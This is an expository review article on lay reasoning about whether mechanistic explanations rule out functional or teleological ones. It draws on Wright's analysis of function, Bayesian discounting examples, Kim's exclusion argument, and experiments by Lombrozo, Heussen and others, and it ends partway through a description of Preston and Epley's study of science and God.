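# Do people think a mechanism rules out a purpose? Competition between mechanistic and teleological explanations in lay reasoning

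## What are mechanistic, functional and reason explanations?

People can explain the same thing in more than one way. When asked why a kitchen knife is sharp, one person might describe how the blade was ground, while another might say that it is for slicing vegetables. An answer that cites parts, processes or proximate causes (the causes nearest to the effect) is a mechanistic explanation. An answer that cites what a thing is for is a teleological explanation, from *telos*, Greek for an end or goal. Cognitive psychologists study how people arrive at such answers, which ones they prefer, and what they infer from them. They have not settled whether the two kinds compete, that is, whether learning how a thing works or came about makes people less willing to say that it has a purpose.

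Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, told people about an invented plant called the narp, which has a speckled pattern. A gene called XP2 causes the speckles, and the speckles attract butterflies, which help to pollinate the plant. "Because of the XP2 gene" is a mechanistic explanation of why narps have speckles. "To attract butterflies" is a functional explanation, which is the kind of teleological explanation that cites the function of a feature, a part or an artifact. Lombrozo and Gwynne worded the question so that people could give either answer or both, because they wanted to see how a person's choice of answer relates to what that person expects of other plants. Everyone who reads about the narp learns both facts, so someone who cites only the gene still knows about the butterflies.

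### From Aristotle to modes of construal

Aristotle held that a person who asks "why?" may want any of four kinds of cause, two of which correspond to the two answers about the narp. The efficient cause is the source of a change, such as the carpenter who makes a table. The final cause is the purpose for which something happens. In Aristotle's example, a man walks about to be healthy. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva point out in *Causal Explanation* that scholars sometimes read the four less as causes than as distinct answers to a why-question. On that reading, we don't need to pick one. Aristotle also used final causes much more freely than most people would now. He thought that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place, as Lombrozo and Carey (2006) note in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*.

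In work that began in the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the distinction into one between "stances", or strategies for interpreting a thing so as to predict and explain what it does. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld illustrate two of these stances with an alarm clock in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*. A person takes the physical stance by tracing the circuit and applying the laws of physics to work out what a button will do. A person who takes the design stance assumes that the clock is sensibly designed and works as designed, and can predict that the alarm will sound in the morning without opening the case. Dennett's third stance, the intentional stance, treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to act rationally on them.

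William James had drawn a similar contrast in 1890 between iron filings and Romeo. If a wall separates the filings from a magnet, they press against it, but Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. He varies his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the magnet.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Frank Keil applied a related idea to children. He argued that even young children have several "modes of construal", including a mechanical one and a teleological one, and that each centres explanations on particular relations. A mode of construal works more like a template for deciding which pieces of knowledge to consult than a body of knowledge about biology or physics. A child looking at a fawn's white spots will wonder how they help the fawn when in the teleological mode, and how they got there when in the mechanical mode.

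Talk of stances and modes suggests that a mind can be in only one at a time, which makes it easy to imagine that they compete. Lombrozo and Gwynne note that if they do, more reasoning of one type should go with less of the other. They also describe the alternative, that the two run in parallel or even support each other. Dennett's account doesn't settle which is right. A person can predict that the clock will ring at seven from either its circuit diagram or the assumption that it is well designed, and can accept both the diagram and the assumption without contradiction.

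### Wright's analysis of function

Teleological explanations seem to explain things by what happens after them. Butterflies visit a narp after its speckles have grown, so it is puzzling how the visits could explain the speckles. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed a solution for deliberate action. If a man crosses the road to get to the other side, "to get to the other side" is short for an intention he had before he set off, and that intention can cause the crossing. This solution doesn't apply to the narp's speckles, because a narp has no intentions.

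Larry Wright's *Teleological Explanations* (1976) covers both cases. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when (1) X is there because it does Z and (2) Z is a consequence of X's being there. In *Functions*, Godfrey Smith notes that this is simpler than the definitions of the 1960s, which ran to at least six lines and four variables. It still separates a thing's functions from its other effects. Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both consequences of having a heart. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump, so only pumping is a function of the heart.

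The narp's speckles meet Wright's conditions because they attract butterflies, and this effect is partly why today's narps have speckles. In earlier generations, speckled plants attracted more butterflies, set more seed and left more speckled descendants. Wright calls such a history a "consequence etiology", meaning a causal process that is sensitive to the consequences of the changes it produces. Natural selection is one such process. Deliberate design is another, because a designer chooses a feature for what it will do, and so is conditioning, in which an animal comes to repeat whatever has brought it food.

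The "because" in Wright's first condition has its ordinary causal sense. On this view, a functional explanation is an abbreviated causal explanation that names an effect and leaves the listener to fill in how earlier instances of that effect helped bring the feature about. The gene and the butterflies then both belong to the causal history of the speckles, since XP2 produced the pattern in this plant and the butterflies are part of the reason plants of this kind carry XP2. Accepting either claim gives no logical ground for denying the other.

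The text about the narp states that the speckles attract butterflies, which meets Wright's condition about consequences. It does not state his other condition, that narps have speckles because the speckles attract butterflies. Anyone who answers "to attract butterflies" has added that step from a general idea of how living things come to have their features.

Wright's analysis is a philosophical account of what functions are, and it need not describe how ordinary people reason about them. Lombrozo and Carey tested whether it does. In one of their stories, a genetic engineer makes gophers with pointy claws, and the claws damage the roots of weeds, which pleases farmers. In one version, the engineer introduced the gene sequence for pointy claws by accident. In another, he chose pointy claws in order to damage roots. In a third, he knew nothing about the roots but saw that gophers with pointy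 claws were popular, so he gave all his gophers pointy claws. Across their experiments, people accepted a teleological explanation only when the function had helped cause the feature, as Wright's analysis predicts. Some people also required the process to fit a general, predictable pattern.

In the accidental version of the gopher story, the account of how the claws arose rules out a purpose. The claws damage roots, but that is not why the gophers have them. A causal explanation can therefore rule out a functional one when it implies that the function played no part in how the trait arose, and the story about XP2 does not imply that.

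Unlike Wright, who looks to a part's history, Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it currently contributes to the whole system. The heart is for pumping because pumping is what it contributes to circulation. On this account, a function can explain why a heart beats as it does but not why hearts exist. Lombrozo and Carey do not judge which account is philosophically correct. They argue only that people do explain why things exist by citing their functions, so an account that rules this out cannot describe how people explain things.

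### Kinds of mechanism and kinds of function

"Mechanism" also has more than one meaning, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of mechanistic explanation. The first describes a constitutive mechanism, which is how a system's parts and their organized activity produce what it does now. An answer to "How do people store memories of events?" would describe a constitutive mechanism. The second describes an origin mechanism, which philosophers also call etiological. This is how something came to exist or to have a feature, as in an answer to "How do children develop the capacity to recall events?"

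Keil divides explanations of origins further in his chapter of *Conjunctive Explanations* (edited by Schupbach and Glass, 2023). His example is the human ability to recognize faces. A constitutive account follows light through the lens and retina to the visual areas of the brain. An ontogenetic account describes how the system develops in an individual from an undifferentiated early embryo. A historical account describes how the ability evolved. The XP2 gene explanation is ontogenetic because it explains how a narp comes to have speckles. It does not explain how the pattern works on a butterfly's eye.

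This gives two reasons to doubt that mechanisms compete with purposes. First, people usually describe a constitutive mechanism in functional terms, so it is unlikely to rule out a function. Keil's example is a threshing machine, whose feeding chute, blower and sieves have names that largely reveal what they are for. Second, a historical origin can be what makes a functional explanation true. Keil counts evolution by natural selection as a special kind of mechanism, and on Wright's analysis that same process gives the narp's speckles their function. A person who explains that speckled plants spread because butterflies preferred them has therefore given both a mechanism and a purpose.

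A why-question seldom makes clear which of these explanations the speaker wants. Keil lists several readings of "Why do birds have wings?" The speaker may want to know what wings are for, how they grow in the embryo, how they evolved, or even, at a stretch, how they keep a bird in the air. Keil suggests that the functional reading often comes to mind first because its answer is the shortest. If so, a person who offers only a function may have settled on one reading of the question and have no view about the others.

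Only some functional explanations imply a designer. Someone can ask what an eyelid is for without supposing that anybody planned it, but someone who asks what a lens cap is for will almost inevitably think of what camera makers intended. Keil calls explanations of the first kind "protofunctional", meaning that they invoke no agents, goals or purposes, and reserves "teleological" for explanations that do. Lombrozo and Carey use "teleological" more broadly, to cover both hearts and telephones, and in that sense a protofunctional explanation is a functional explanation without a designer. Biologists routinely give such explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) reports that scholars largely regard notions of function and purpose as impossible to eliminate from modern biology.

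This difference alone can determine whether a mechanism clashes with a purpose. Keil compares a natural diamond with a synthetic one. The claim that a natural diamond is designed to be hard, so that a wearer will not scratch it, fits poorly with the explanation that strong bonds hold its carbon in a rigid crystal. For a synthetic diamond, the same two explanations fit together well. Both crystals are equally rigid, but the synthetic diamond has a maker who wanted it hard, while the natural one has no maker unless one believes in a creator. Keil presents several of his judgments about which explanations suit which things as speculation that still needs testing, but this contrast is hard to dispute.

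### Reasons and what lies behind them

People's actions can also be explained by reasons or by causal history. A reason explanation cites the beliefs and desires in light of which an agent chose an action. A causal-history explanation cites what lay behind those reasons, such as upbringing, personality or culture. In an example from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, a professor springs a quiz on her class. It would be a reason explanation to say that she wanted her students to master the material and believed a quiz would help. It would be a causal-history explanation to say that she is strict, or that she went to a school where surprise tests were common.

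Reason explanations share features with both the mechanistic and the teleological explanations in the narp example. They are teleological because they name a goal. But Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld also treat the goal as shorthand for a desire and a belief that came before the action and caused it, and mechanistic explanations cite proximate causes. Causal histories are also hard to classify. They cite causes and no goal, but "she is strict" describes no parts or process. So evidence that people trade off reasons against causal histories is a loose guide to whether they trade off purposes against mechanisms.

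### Four things that researchers call competition

The claim that two explanations compete has meant at least four different things in experiments, depending on what the researchers measured.

| Measure | What would count as competition in the case of the narp |
|---|---|
| Rating or belief | People who have accepted the gene give "to attract butterflies" a lower rating than they otherwise would |
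| Forced choice | People who must pick the better of the two answers pick the gene |
| Free answer | People mention the gene and leave out the butterflies |
| Inference | People who explain the speckles by the gene expect less of a new plant that shares only the butterflies |

Only the measure of rating or belief captures discounting, in which people lower their belief in an explanation, or their rating of it, because they have accepted another. But people can rate an explanation lower and still believe it. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe an experiment that Denis Hilton published in 1996, in which people judged the explanation that a watch broke because a hammer hit it. They found it fairly good, relevant and likely to be true. After they learned that the hammer had hit the watch during a routine test at a watch factory, they rated the explanation as less good and less relevant, but their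 ratings of its probability stayed high. Similarly, people may come to like a functional explanation less without believing any less in the function.

Forced-choice tasks make explanations compete by requiring children to pick one, even if they think both are true. In a study by Keil, children heard that one person thinks plants are green because it is better for the plants and helps there to be more of them, while another thinks it is because tiny parts in the plants mix to give a green colour. The children had to say which reason was better. In a similar task, the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked whether a rock was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. These tasks show which kind of explanation a child favours, which is what both psychologists wanted to know, but choosing one explanation isn't evidence that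 the child disbelieves the other.

Giving only one kind of explanation is even weaker evidence of competition. Lombrozo and Gwynne asked people for an answer "in a sentence", and people who have one sentence tend to say one thing. Of those asked about a plant or an animal, 21 percent gave both a mechanistic and a functional explanation, compared with only 5 percent of those asked about an artifact. The same people's inferences showed no matching trade-off. How readily they extended a property to a new item with the same mechanism was almost unrelated to how readily they extended it to an item with the same function (a correlation of 0.046, where zero means no relation), and in a second experiment the relation was mildly positive, at 0.210. But inference can be measured in other ways, and Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point to a different comparison in the same data. For living things, people who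 had offered a functional explanation relied less on shared mechanisms than people who had not.

None of these measures directly tests whether people think the explanations are compatible. A researcher has to ask them whether the gene and the butterflies can both be correct explanations, and their answer is a compatibility judgment.

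## When should accepting one explanation lower belief in another?

Two explanations can both be correct, but accepting one can still be a good reason to doubt the other. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of someone who has bought a new lawn sprinkler. She finds the grass wet in the morning and concludes that the sprinkler came on overnight. She becomes less sure when she reads that it rained. Rain doesn't stop a sprinkler from running, so both may have watered the lawn. But her evidence for the sprinkler was the wet grass, and the rain would have made the grass wet anyway.

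If a gene and a purpose compete as explanations the way rain and a sprinkler do, people who learn that a gene produces a narp's speckles should become less confident that the speckles are for attracting butterflies. Whether they compete in this way depends on how the gene and the purpose are causally related, and we can work out what each possible relation implies with basic probability theory.

### Kelley's discounting principle

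In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley turned the sprinkler pattern into a general principle. *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (Pirok, 1983) quotes him as saying that people discount the role of a cause in producing an effect "if other causes are also present". Kelley thought that people have schemas, or general impressions of how causes combine. The principle applies most clearly when any one of several causes could have produced the effect alone, a case he called multiple sufficient causes. Once a person knows that one of these causes was present, she can explain the effect without the others.

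Kelley's principle doesn't specify how far belief should fall. Khemlani and Oppenheimer compare a person's belief that the sprinkler was on at three moments: before she sees the grass, after she sees that it is wet, and after she learns that it rained. Seeing the wet grass raises her belief, and learning of the rain lowers it. If her belief returns to where it started, she has "explained away" the sprinkler, which most researchers regard as rational. If it falls below where it started, they call this discounting in the strict sense, and whether it is ever rational is more controversial. Many researchers use "discounting" for both.

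Learning that another possible cause was present may not be enough to lower belief in the first. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) found that this information did not change people's estimates of the probability that the first cause had influenced the event. Those estimates fell when people learned that the second cause had definitely influenced it. For a wet lawn, the first kind of information would be that it rained, and the second that the rain soaked the grass.

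By the 1990s, psychologists had argued that people discount too much, too little and about the right amount. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick tried to settle the matter in 1995 by working out how much discounting is rational. As Khemlani and Oppenheimer explain, the answer turns on four things:

- how probable each cause was to begin with
- how reliably each cause produces the effect
- whether the causes tend to occur together
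- how many possible causes there are

How far belief should fall depends on each of these, so we can't call someone's discounting excessive until we know what they assume about the causes.

The way researchers measure discounting can also exaggerate it. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a 1998 review by John McClure, who objected to a common design in which people explain an action by marking a single scale that runs from the person to the situation. On such a scale, people cannot give the situation more credit without giving the person less. Many discounting effects disappeared when researchers used separate scales.

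### Two independent causes

Suppose an effect has two possible causes, A and B. Each is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each is sufficient for the effect, and nothing else produces it.

The effect fails to occur only when both causes are absent, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it occurs with probability 0.19. Cause A is present with probability 0.1, and the effect always occurs when A is present. Someone who sees the effect should therefore raise her belief in A from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If she then learns that B was present, she knows the effect would have happened with or without A. The effect is then no longer evidence for A, and her belief in A should return to 0.1.

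Belief in A returns to 0.1 only because B is sufficient for the effect. If each cause produced the effect only half the time, learning that B is present would leave belief in A at about 0.14, because the effect is somewhat more likely with both causes than with B alone. As long as the causes are independent and neither interferes with the other, belief in A should never fall below where it started.

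Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, report that people tend to explain away less than this calculation requires. They asked people to estimate probabilities in a story about Ling fever, an invented disease carried by three types of mosquito. Their results suggest that people may suppose the causes reinforce one another, and may also ignore a change in probability that seems too small to be meaningful. So if people do discount purposes heavily when they learn of mechanisms, it is probably not because they explain away too much in general.

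Cruz and colleagues also describe a case in which learning of one cause should raise belief in another. Suppose two of the mosquito types, Reb and Mar, very rarely bite, but almost always bite together when they do. A patient with Ling fever who learns that a Reb mosquito bit him may then have more reason to think a Mar mosquito did too. The Reb bite helps explain the fever, which weakens one reason to suspect a Mar bite, but it is also evidence that a Mar mosquito bit him, and that evidence can outweigh the weakening.

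### A purpose that works through a mechanism

A purpose and its mechanism are more closely connected than two mosquitoes that bite together, because the purpose often has its effect through the mechanism. On Wright's analysis, the narp's speckles get their purpose from their history, and that history can only produce speckles through something in the plant, such as a gene.

Suppose a botanist has never seen a narp. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that butterflies have favoured speckled narps over the generations, in which case any speckles would have a purpose. If butterflies have favoured them, she expects narps to carry a gene for speckles with probability 0.9. If not, narps might still carry the gene by chance, with probability 0.1. Narps have speckles exactly when they have the gene.

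She then sees a narp, and it has speckles. The probability that the purpose is real and the plant has speckles was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that there is no purpose and the plant has speckles was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her belief in the purpose should therefore rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. It should stay at 0.9 when a geneticist tells her that a gene produces the speckles. She could already infer the gene from the speckles, so she has learned nothing new about the purpose.

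Finding a mechanism can even raise belief in a purpose. Suppose a virus also produces speckles in one in ten of the plants that lack the gene. Seeing speckles now raises the botanist's belief in the purpose only to about 0.83, because the virus might have caused them. When she learns that this plant has the gene, her belief should rise to 0.9.

Not everyone will picture the causes this way. A person might think that a feature comes either from a purpose or from a blind physical process, much as water on a lawn comes either from a sprinkler or from rain. On learning about the gene, he would lower his belief in the purpose. That inference would be sound given his assumptions, but he would be wrong to treat the gene and the purpose as separate sources of the speckles. This complicates experiments such as Daniel Heussen's, which test whether a mechanistic explanation lowers endorsement of a functional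 one. Endorsement could fall because participants reason badly about probabilities, or because they reason well from a mistaken view of the causes.

### A mechanism that points to a by-product

Some mechanisms are good evidence against a purpose. Suppose someone finds a stone with a sharp edge and thinks it equally likely that a person meant it for cutting and that its sharpness is a by-product of something else. Either frost split the stone or somebody struck it with another one. Frost sharpened 10 percent of the stones meant for cutting, because people sometimes choose a stone that is already sharp. It sharpened 90 percent of the by-products, and the rest are waste chips from toolmaking.

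If the finder learns that frost split the stone, her belief that it was meant for cutting should fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05/0.50 = 0.1.

The same rule gives the right answer for the gene and for the frost. It is Bayes' theorem in terms of odds, a form that Khemlani and Oppenheimer trace in this field to work by Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in 1975:

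odds of the purpose after finding the mechanism = odds before × P(mechanism | purpose) / P(mechanism | no purpose)

P(mechanism | purpose) is the probability of finding the mechanism if the purpose is real. For the gene, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so even odds become nine to one in favour of the purpose. For the frost, the ratio is one-ninth, so even odds become nine to one against it. For the engineer who gave gophers pointy claws by accident, the ratio is zero, so that origin rules out a purpose.

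Learning only that a feature has some mechanism gives a ratio of one, because features have mechanisms whether or not they have a purpose. The person who found the stone can check this before she examines it. She thinks frost and striking are equally likely. Frost would take her belief to 0.1 and striking would take it to 0.9, so the average is 0.5, her current belief. If she expected her belief to fall whichever mechanism she found, she should have lowered it before looking.

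A particular mechanism can therefore be evidence against a purpose, but the mere existence of a mechanism is not, unless a person thinks that purposes work without mechanisms. For example, someone who believed that a god painted the speckles on each narp directly would have reason to doubt this after learning that a gene causes them.

### Kim's exclusion argument

These calculations all assume that a purpose can be a cause along with the mechanism that carries it out. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought this assumption needs defending, at least for human action. In *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion* (1993), he asks whether physiology and a person's goals and beliefs can both explain why the person climbs a ladder. Norman Malcolm had argued in 1968 that once we have set out the physiological causes of an action, we can no longer explain it by the agent's reasons. Alvin Goldman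 replied that the two kinds of explanation are compatible.

Moore (2016) presents Kim's reasoning in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*. If an event in the climber's nervous system is sufficient for the climbing, then she would have climbed whether or not she had the belief and the desire. The belief and the desire therefore seem unnecessary, and parsimony favours leaving them out. Kim concluded that there can be "no more than a single complete and independent explanation" of any one event.

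The word "independent" allows an exception, because a belief may depend on a brain state. Kim at first allowed that a mental event could share in the causal power of the brain state it depends on, but he later dismissed this idea as a gimmick because the brain state is a sufficient cause by itself. Moore argues that explanations should follow the same rule, so a complete neural explanation of why people sleep would make "because they are tired" unnecessary.

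*Experiments on causal exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, 2021) sets out one version of the argument, which concerns higher-level properties that different physical properties can realize. Pain, for instance, might consist in one kind of brain state in a human and another in an octopus. The first premise is that a pain gets whatever causal power it has on a given occasion from the brain state that realizes it. So if the pain makes someone cry out, the brain state does too. The second premise is that a property and its realizer cannot both cause the same effect. Together, the premises imply that the brain state causes the cry and the pain doesn't.

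Philosophers have resisted this in several ways. Some accept that the pain and the brain state both cause the cry and see nothing wrong with that. Others, such as Christian List and Peter Menzies, argue that in typical cases the lower-level property is not a cause. In a well-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one. The cause seems to be that the thing is red, rather than that it is crimson, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. *Mechanism and purpose* (2011) instead defends purposes directly. It argues that a mechanistic explanation describes a stable relation between a mechanism and its effect, and a teleological explanation describes one between a goal and the means to it. Each is complete on its own, and replacing either with the other would lose part of the explanation.

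Even if Kim is right, his argument is a bigger problem for some teleological explanations than for others. His principle is that no event can have more than one sufficient cause "occurring at any given time". This applies to explanations that cite a person's reasons, because a belief and the brain state that realizes it occur at the same time. It doesn't apply to explaining the narp's speckles by butterfly visits, because the butterflies visited earlier generations, before the gene produced the speckles on today's plants.

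### Do laypeople share Kim's intuition?

Kim claimed his conclusion arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". If so, ordinary people would tend to think that a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one, and they might reject purposes for the same reason. Blanchard and colleagues tested this in three experiments. They used invented plants and rocks instead of minds because some people may not think mental states are physical.

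In the first experiment, 68 people imagined being scientists on a fictional planet. Some read about yorgis, plants that give lizards a harmless condition called arteritis, in which small tears form in the linings of the arteries. In one version, all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which crack the linings by bumping against them. In the other, some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and others of beta-molecules, whose sharp edges cut the linings. In both versions, a lizard ate a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and developed arteritis. People chose whether the plant caused this "because it is a yorgi" or "because it is made of alpha-molecules". Others read about rocks and answered similar questions.

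Kim's argument applies only when there are two kinds of yorgi. When there is one, being a yorgi might be the same as being made of alpha-molecules, which would leave no separate cause to exclude. People who share his intuition should therefore favour the molecules more when there are two kinds. Blanchard and colleagues found the reverse. They looked first at the 52 people who agreed that a yorgi (or a rock) is nothing more than the particles that make it up. These people clearly favoured the molecules when there was one kind and had no significant preference when there were two.

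The second experiment let participants accept both answers. Its 322 participants read that two colleagues, Alice and Bob, had each given one of the answers, and judged whether only Alice, only Bob, or both were right. Blanchard and colleagues also varied the verb, because some philosophers think that exclusion is a problem only if causing something means physically producing it. The table shows the judgments for the version with two kinds, among people who accepted the "nothing more than" statement.

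| Wording of the question | Only what it is made of | Only the kind of thing it is | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "made the difference" | 22.6% | 22.6% | 54.8% |
| "caused" | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| "physically produced" | 12.9% | 9.7% | 77.4% |

Most people accepted both answers under every wording, and asking about physical production did not make them more likely to agree with Kim. When there was only one kind, 74 to 88 percent accepted both. When there were two kinds, people were more likely to answer that only the kind of thing mattered, which is the opposite of Kim's view, but only a minority gave this answer.

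The third experiment, with 218 people, tested another version of Kim's argument, in which a higher-level property can cause a higher-level effect only by causing whatever physically realizes that effect. Arteritis now came in two forms, one for each kind of yorgi. Heavy molecules stretched the artery linings, and pointed ones made tiny holes in them. People judged what had caused a lizard's arteritis and, separately, what had caused the holes in its arteries.

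Of the 65 people who read about two kinds and accepted the "nothing more than" statement, 39 said that both the molecules and being a yorgi caused the arteritis, and 16 said that the molecules alone did. For the holes, 43 of the same 65 said that the molecules alone were the cause. Many people therefore treated being a yorgi as a cause of the arteritis but not of the holes that the arteritis consisted of, which conflicts with Kim's premise.

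People do sometimes exclude a higher-level cause, as they did with the holes. But being a yorgi does not determine whether a lizard gets holes or stretched linings, whereas the molecules do. When all yorgis had the same molecules, more than 80 percent of people accepted both causes of the holes. So people seem to reject a higher-level cause when it is too general for the effect in question, not simply because a lower-level cause is sufficient. Similarly, attracting butterflies may explain why the narp has a conspicuous pattern without explaining why the pattern is speckled rather than striped, so someone asking specifically about the speckles could reasonably prefer the gene.

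Blanchard and colleagues recruited all their participants online in the United States and acknowledge that their materials were narrow. Each higher-level cause had only two possible make-ups, and participants read a detailed account of how each one worked. People might give less credit to lower-level causes that are numerous or hard to specify, as when a rise in interest rates lowers inflation. The experiments also didn't test explanations that cite a purpose. "Yorgi" refers to a kind of plant rather than to what the plant is for, so someone who accepts both being a yorgi and the plant's molecules as causes might still think that a gene rules out a purpose.

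## Does a mechanistic explanation lower endorsement of a functional one?

A direct test of whether a genetic explanation makes people doubt a purpose needs two groups. One group rates a functional explanation by itself, and the other rates it after accepting a mechanistic explanation of the same thing. If accepting the mechanism leads people to discount the function, the second group would give lower ratings.

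Daniel Heussen studied this question in *When functions and causes compete* (*Thinking & Reasoning*, 2010). Lombrozo and Gwynne report his main result as people discounting functional explanations in favour of mechanistic ones, but only for artifacts. They don't report how large the effect was, or whether a functional explanation also lowered people's ratings of a mechanistic one.

In an earlier paper, *‘Emeralds are expensive because they are rare’*, Heussen and Hampton point out that researchers had mostly studied explanations of events. They found that people regularly explain one property by another, for example by saying that axes are dangerous because they are sharp. The standard cases of discounting, such as the wet lawn, are also events. But people usually give purposes for lasting properties, such as the sharpness of a blade or the speckles on a plant, so findings from cases like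 the wet lawn may not apply to them.

### Why only artifacts?

It is surprising that Heussen found discounting for artifacts in particular, because a maker who wants an artifact to have some property must find a way to produce it. Lombrozo and Gwynne's invented artifacts include the draham, a garment made of thick cloth. The cloth is thick because weavers make it on a special double loom, and the thickness protects the wearer from rough underbrush. A weaver who wanted to protect the wearer would have a good reason to use such a loom. So learning about the loom shouldn't lower anyone's belief in the purpose, and by the odds rule might raise it. If anything, we might expect mechanisms to cast more doubt on purposes in living things, where nobody chose the mechanism.

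But some mechanisms in artifacts look less deliberate. Another of Lombrozo and Gwynne's inventions is the blig, a paintbrush with firm bristles for painting inside fine cracks in wood. The bristles are firm because the makers treat them with a pigment called P7. Pigments normally add colour, so a reader could suspect that the makers wanted coloured bristles and got firm ones as a side effect.

Suppose she starts with even odds that the makers wanted firm bristles. She thinks that makers who wanted them would use a pigment one time in ten, and that when bristles turn out firm by accident, a pigment is responsible half the time. Learning about P7 should then lower her belief that the firmness has a purpose from 0.5 to about 0.17. This would be reasonable, and it would be discounting in the loose sense.

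Mechanisms in living things also vary in how easily they suggest a side effect. Lombrozo and Gwynne also describe the slive, a mammal whose tail grows fur when ultraviolet light falls on it. The fur keeps the tail warm, but it is easier to imagine the fur as a side effect of sunlight than a narp's speckles as a side effect of something else. An experiment could therefore find more discounting for artifacts than for living things, or the reverse, just because of the mechanisms it used as examples. Lombrozo and Gwynne had four examples of each kind and warn against drawing conclusions about whole domains from so few. The same warning applies to Heussen's result unless his artifacts and living things were equally likely to suggest a side effect.

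Living things may instead be the special case, with people generally willing to give up a functional explanation when they learn of a mechanism, but not when the thing is alive. Lombrozo and Gwynne list Heussen's work among findings that fit a privileged status for functional explanations in biology. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know how people rated the functional explanations before they learned of any mechanism. If they rated them much higher for living things to begin with, a small drop might have been harder to detect there.

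### Lower ratings without lower belief

People may rate a functional explanation lower without believing it less. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found in three studies that people rate an explanation partly by how useful it is for their next task. They compared mechanistic explanations, teleological explanations and formal ones, which cite the category a thing belongs to ("because it is a narp"). Although all three kinds were legitimate, people rated mechanistic explanations higher when they expected to make further inferences from proximate causes than when they expected to reason from functions or categories. So a passage about the XP2 gene might lower ratings of "to attract butterflies" simply because readers expect the next question to be about genes.

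Lombrozo and Gwynne's second experiment provides more direct evidence that a mechanistic explanation can make people cite functions less without giving them any reason to doubt those functions. They had 484 people read about the mechanism and function of two invented things. They then explained a feature of each thing, either by its mechanism (narps have speckles because of the XP2 gene) or by its function (narps have speckles to attract butterflies). Each person got the same kind of explanation for both things. Afterwards, people read about two new things, again with both a mechanism and a function, and explained a feature of each in a sentence.

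The table shows how often people cited a function in their own answers, whether or not they also cited a mechanism. The first row comes from Lombrozo and Gwynne's first experiment, in which people saw no sample explanations.

| Sample explanations people had seen | Living things | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 81% |
| Functional | 71% | 79% |
| Mechanistic | 58% | 70% |

People who had seen mechanistic samples cited functions significantly less often than people who had seen functional ones. The functional samples seem to have made little difference, since people who saw them cited functions about as often as people who saw none. This suggests the gap arose mainly because the mechanistic samples made people less likely to cite functions. However, the people who saw no samples were in a separate experiment with different participants and procedures, so comparisons with them are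 less secure than the comparison between the two groups in the second experiment.

Discounting can't explain the drop, because the mechanism and the missing function belonged to different things. In one of the new items, a reptile called the brollig gets its stripes from minerals in its diet, and the stripes help it hide from predators. Learning that a gene gives narps their speckles is no reason to doubt that a brollig's stripes help it hide. About half of the participants even switched domains, for example from garments and lamps to plants and animals, and Lombrozo and Gwynne did not detect a weaker effect among them. The samples may have brought one kind of answer to mind, or people may have taken them as a guide to what the experimenters wanted.

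A good test of discounting therefore needs a third group, who read a mechanistic explanation of something unrelated before they rate "to attract butterflies". If their ratings fall as much as the ratings of people who read about the narp's gene, the explanation about the gene isn't what lowers them. A general shift towards mechanistic answers probably wouldn't produce Heussen's pattern by itself, though. Lombrozo and Gwynne's samples reduced functional answers by similar amounts for living things and artifacts, whereas Heussen found discounting only for artifacts.

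The wording of the question also matters, because people can say that a thing has a purpose without using the purpose to explain it. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, writing in *Mind & Language*, call this "mere teleology" and distinguish it from teleological explanation, in which people think that the purpose explains the object. One of their experiments concerns objects designed for one purpose but now widely used for another. Suppose a family keeps umbrellas in an old milk churn. They might well say that the churn is for umbrellas, but they wouldn't say that it exists because of umbrellas.

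Learning about a mechanism could change how people explain an object's features without changing what they think the object is for. Someone who learns that frost sharpened a stone may stop explaining its edge by its use for cutting, yet still regard the stone as a cutting tool. If researchers ask her only why the stone is sharp, she will seem to have stopped believing in its purpose, and if they ask only what it is for, they may find no effect. They would have to ask both questions to find out which belief the mechanism changed.

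### Science and God as rival explanations

Preston and Epley (2009), in *Science and God*, looked for competition between two much broader explanations, science and religion. Preston says in the University of Illinois' *God or Science* (2009) that each explains a great deal, but if both are "ultimate explanations", they must conflict at some point because they can't both explain everything. She and Epley expected that raising the value of one as an explanation would make people think less of the other.

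In Preston and Epley's first experiment, half of the participants read a passage that supported some scientific theories, while the other half read that the same theories "raised more questions than they answered", as Live Science's *God and Science* reports. Preston and Epley then used an implicit measure, which infers an attitude from how fast people respond, instead of asking participants what they thought of science or God.

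The participants sorted words such as "awful" into positive and negative. Before each word, the computer flashed "science", "God" or a neutral word for 15 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice it consciously. Researchers who use this method assume that a flashed word speeds up responses to words with a similar feel. They therefore infer that a person has a positive association with science if she sorts "great" faster after "science" than after the neutral word, and a negative one if she sorts "awful" faster.

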